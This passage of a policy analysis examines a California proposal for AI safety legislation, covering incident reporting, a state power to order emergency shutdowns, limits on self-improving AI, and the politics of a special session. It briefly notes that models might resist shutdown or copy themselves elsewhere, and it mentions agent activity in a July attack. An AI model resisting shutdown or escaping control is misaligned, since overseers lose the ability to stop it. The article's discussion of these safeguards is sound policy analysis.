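| State-set standards for safety, security and transparency | From the start |
| Independent testing and verification | From the start |
| A demonstrated ability to shut models down | From the start |
| Disclosure of the computing power used to automate AI development | From the start |
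| Incident reports | Within 48 hours of a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if a catastrophe is imminent |
| Emergency shutdown order | When danger is imminent and the developer can't or won't contain it |
| Limits on AI that builds its successors | When officials find a catastrophic risk |

The plan is therefore closer to SB 1047 than to a compromise in which mandates apply only after a trigger is met. It may cover more developers than either of Wiener's bills, because the governor's announcement refers to baseline standards for "all AI developers". If a bill followed that wording, it would cover startups that SB 53's thresholds exempt. That would strengthen the case for triggers, because with them a small company with a weak model could have very few obligations until its model became dangerous.

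CalMatters lists several other proposals, including whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees and a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund the state's public computing cluster. The report covers only catastrophic risk, but its co-authors argue that a system of credentialed auditors would later make it easier to test models for other harms, such as discrimination.

The shutdown power has most of the five parts. According to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an account of the report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the developer must try to contain the problem first. The state could step in only if the developer had failed or refused to act, and only in exceptional cases, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack. A company could challenge the order in court but would have to obey it in the meantime. The report treats a full shutdown as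 a last resort and acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to stop.

Companies would also have to prepare for an order by working with cloud providers on procedures for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Outsiders would regularly test whether a model could resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. These tests are probably the most useful part of the proposal, since an order only works if companies can carry it out.

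Officials would probably not have used the power in July, because they never knew of the danger while OpenAI was refusing to stop it. The 48-hour deadline wouldn't have helped with that attack if the clock started when OpenAI found out. The deadline might have helped earlier, if the wider definition had led OpenAI to report its agents' activity in May.

California would be able to cap both the development and the use of AI that builds its successors. Ziosi and her co-authors had also urged the state to prepare for this process, called recursive self-improvement. Newsom had not included these limits in the changes he listed in September.

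The threshold would be hard to define. Companies would have to disclose how much computing power they used to automate AI development, but that figure doesn't show whether people or AI systems are making the decisions. One company might use 40 percent of its research computing on experiments that its scientists designed and an AI system ran. Another might use 5 percent on agents that chose the experiments, judged the results and changed the next model. The second company is much closer to the danger described in the report, but a cap based on computing power would restrict the first. A better indicator might be whether a person has to approve each change to the next model, though companies could meet that requirement with cursory approvals.

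Representative Ro Khanna would not wait for a threshold to be met. In the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026), he calls for a ban on self-improving AI and for liability or criminal penalties when a company's AI does something illegal. Such a ban is hard to define, as a cap is, because programmers already use AI to write the code for new models.

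### Who decides that there is an emergency?

The Bureau of AI objects that identifying an "emergency" under the California proposal takes judgment rather than measurement. That is true of the governor's summary, and the examples of threats to life and major cyberattacks settle only the easy cases. An official would still have to decide how likely deaths were, how soon they might occur, and whether a developer that promised a fix by the next day was refusing to act.

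Officials with discretion can do too much or too little. The Trump administration's June order against Anthropic's models shows the risk of overreach, since outsiders still can't tell whether it was justified. The Office of Emergency Services' view that the July hack fell below SB 53's threshold shows, to a lesser degree, the risk of inaction. A future governor might hesitate to shut down a company that employs thousands of Californians, or be eager to shut down one that had criticized him.

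An automatic trigger would limit both kinds of abuse, but it would be easier to game and might force an obviously mistaken shutdown. It is probably better to make the ordinary duties automatic and leave only the emergency order to judgment. That order needs strong safeguards, because a company would have to obey it while its case was pending, and a slow court could turn a mistaken order into a shutdown lasting months. An early expiry date, which the AI Kill Switch Act lacks, would reduce this danger, though a judge asked to extend the order might need more than a few days to understand the evidence.

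### Thirty days to pass a bill

On 23 November Newsom said that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, as Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. No bill number or public text had appeared by early December, so outsiders could judge the draft only by the recommendations behind it. Much will depend on how the text defines "imminent" and the companies it covers.

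KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) reports that Newsom expected the next administration to finish the work anyway, but "five, six months later". He said he was ready to call a special session if legislative leaders were willing. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reports that on 30 September he had already left that possibility open.

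The timetable almost requires a special session. Lawmakers return on 7 December. In a regular session, California's constitution bars them from acting on a bill until the 31st day after its introduction unless three-quarters of the chamber waives the rule, and Newsom will have left office by then. The rule doesn't apply to special sessions, and an ordinary law passed in one takes effect about three months after the session ends. An ordinary law passed in the regular session next summer would not take effect until January 2028, so a special session could save much more than the five or six months Newsom mentioned. But 30 days is very little time to define an emergency, and rushed drafting can leave a law with a definition of an incident that doesn't cover the next one.

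Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). He told CalMatters that he would work with the legislature to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". In that statement he didn't mention compulsory verification or limits on self-improving AI, the parts that would most change how the companies work.

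Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, told CalMatters that the company was encouraged to see the report move the discussion forward on issues such as independent evaluation, but he did not endorse the shutdown power. OpenAI had asked the state in August for mandatory monitoring and stronger security, which overlap with the proposed containment rules, but not for a state power to shut down its models.

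Senator Scott Wiener won't be in Sacramento to steer the bill because voters elected him in November to Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress, where he has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation. Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum. When members of Congress called for emergency legislation in September, House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that lawmakers must not "smother American innovation" or the country would lose the race with China. Republicans have since lost their House majority, but President Trump can still veto a federal bill.
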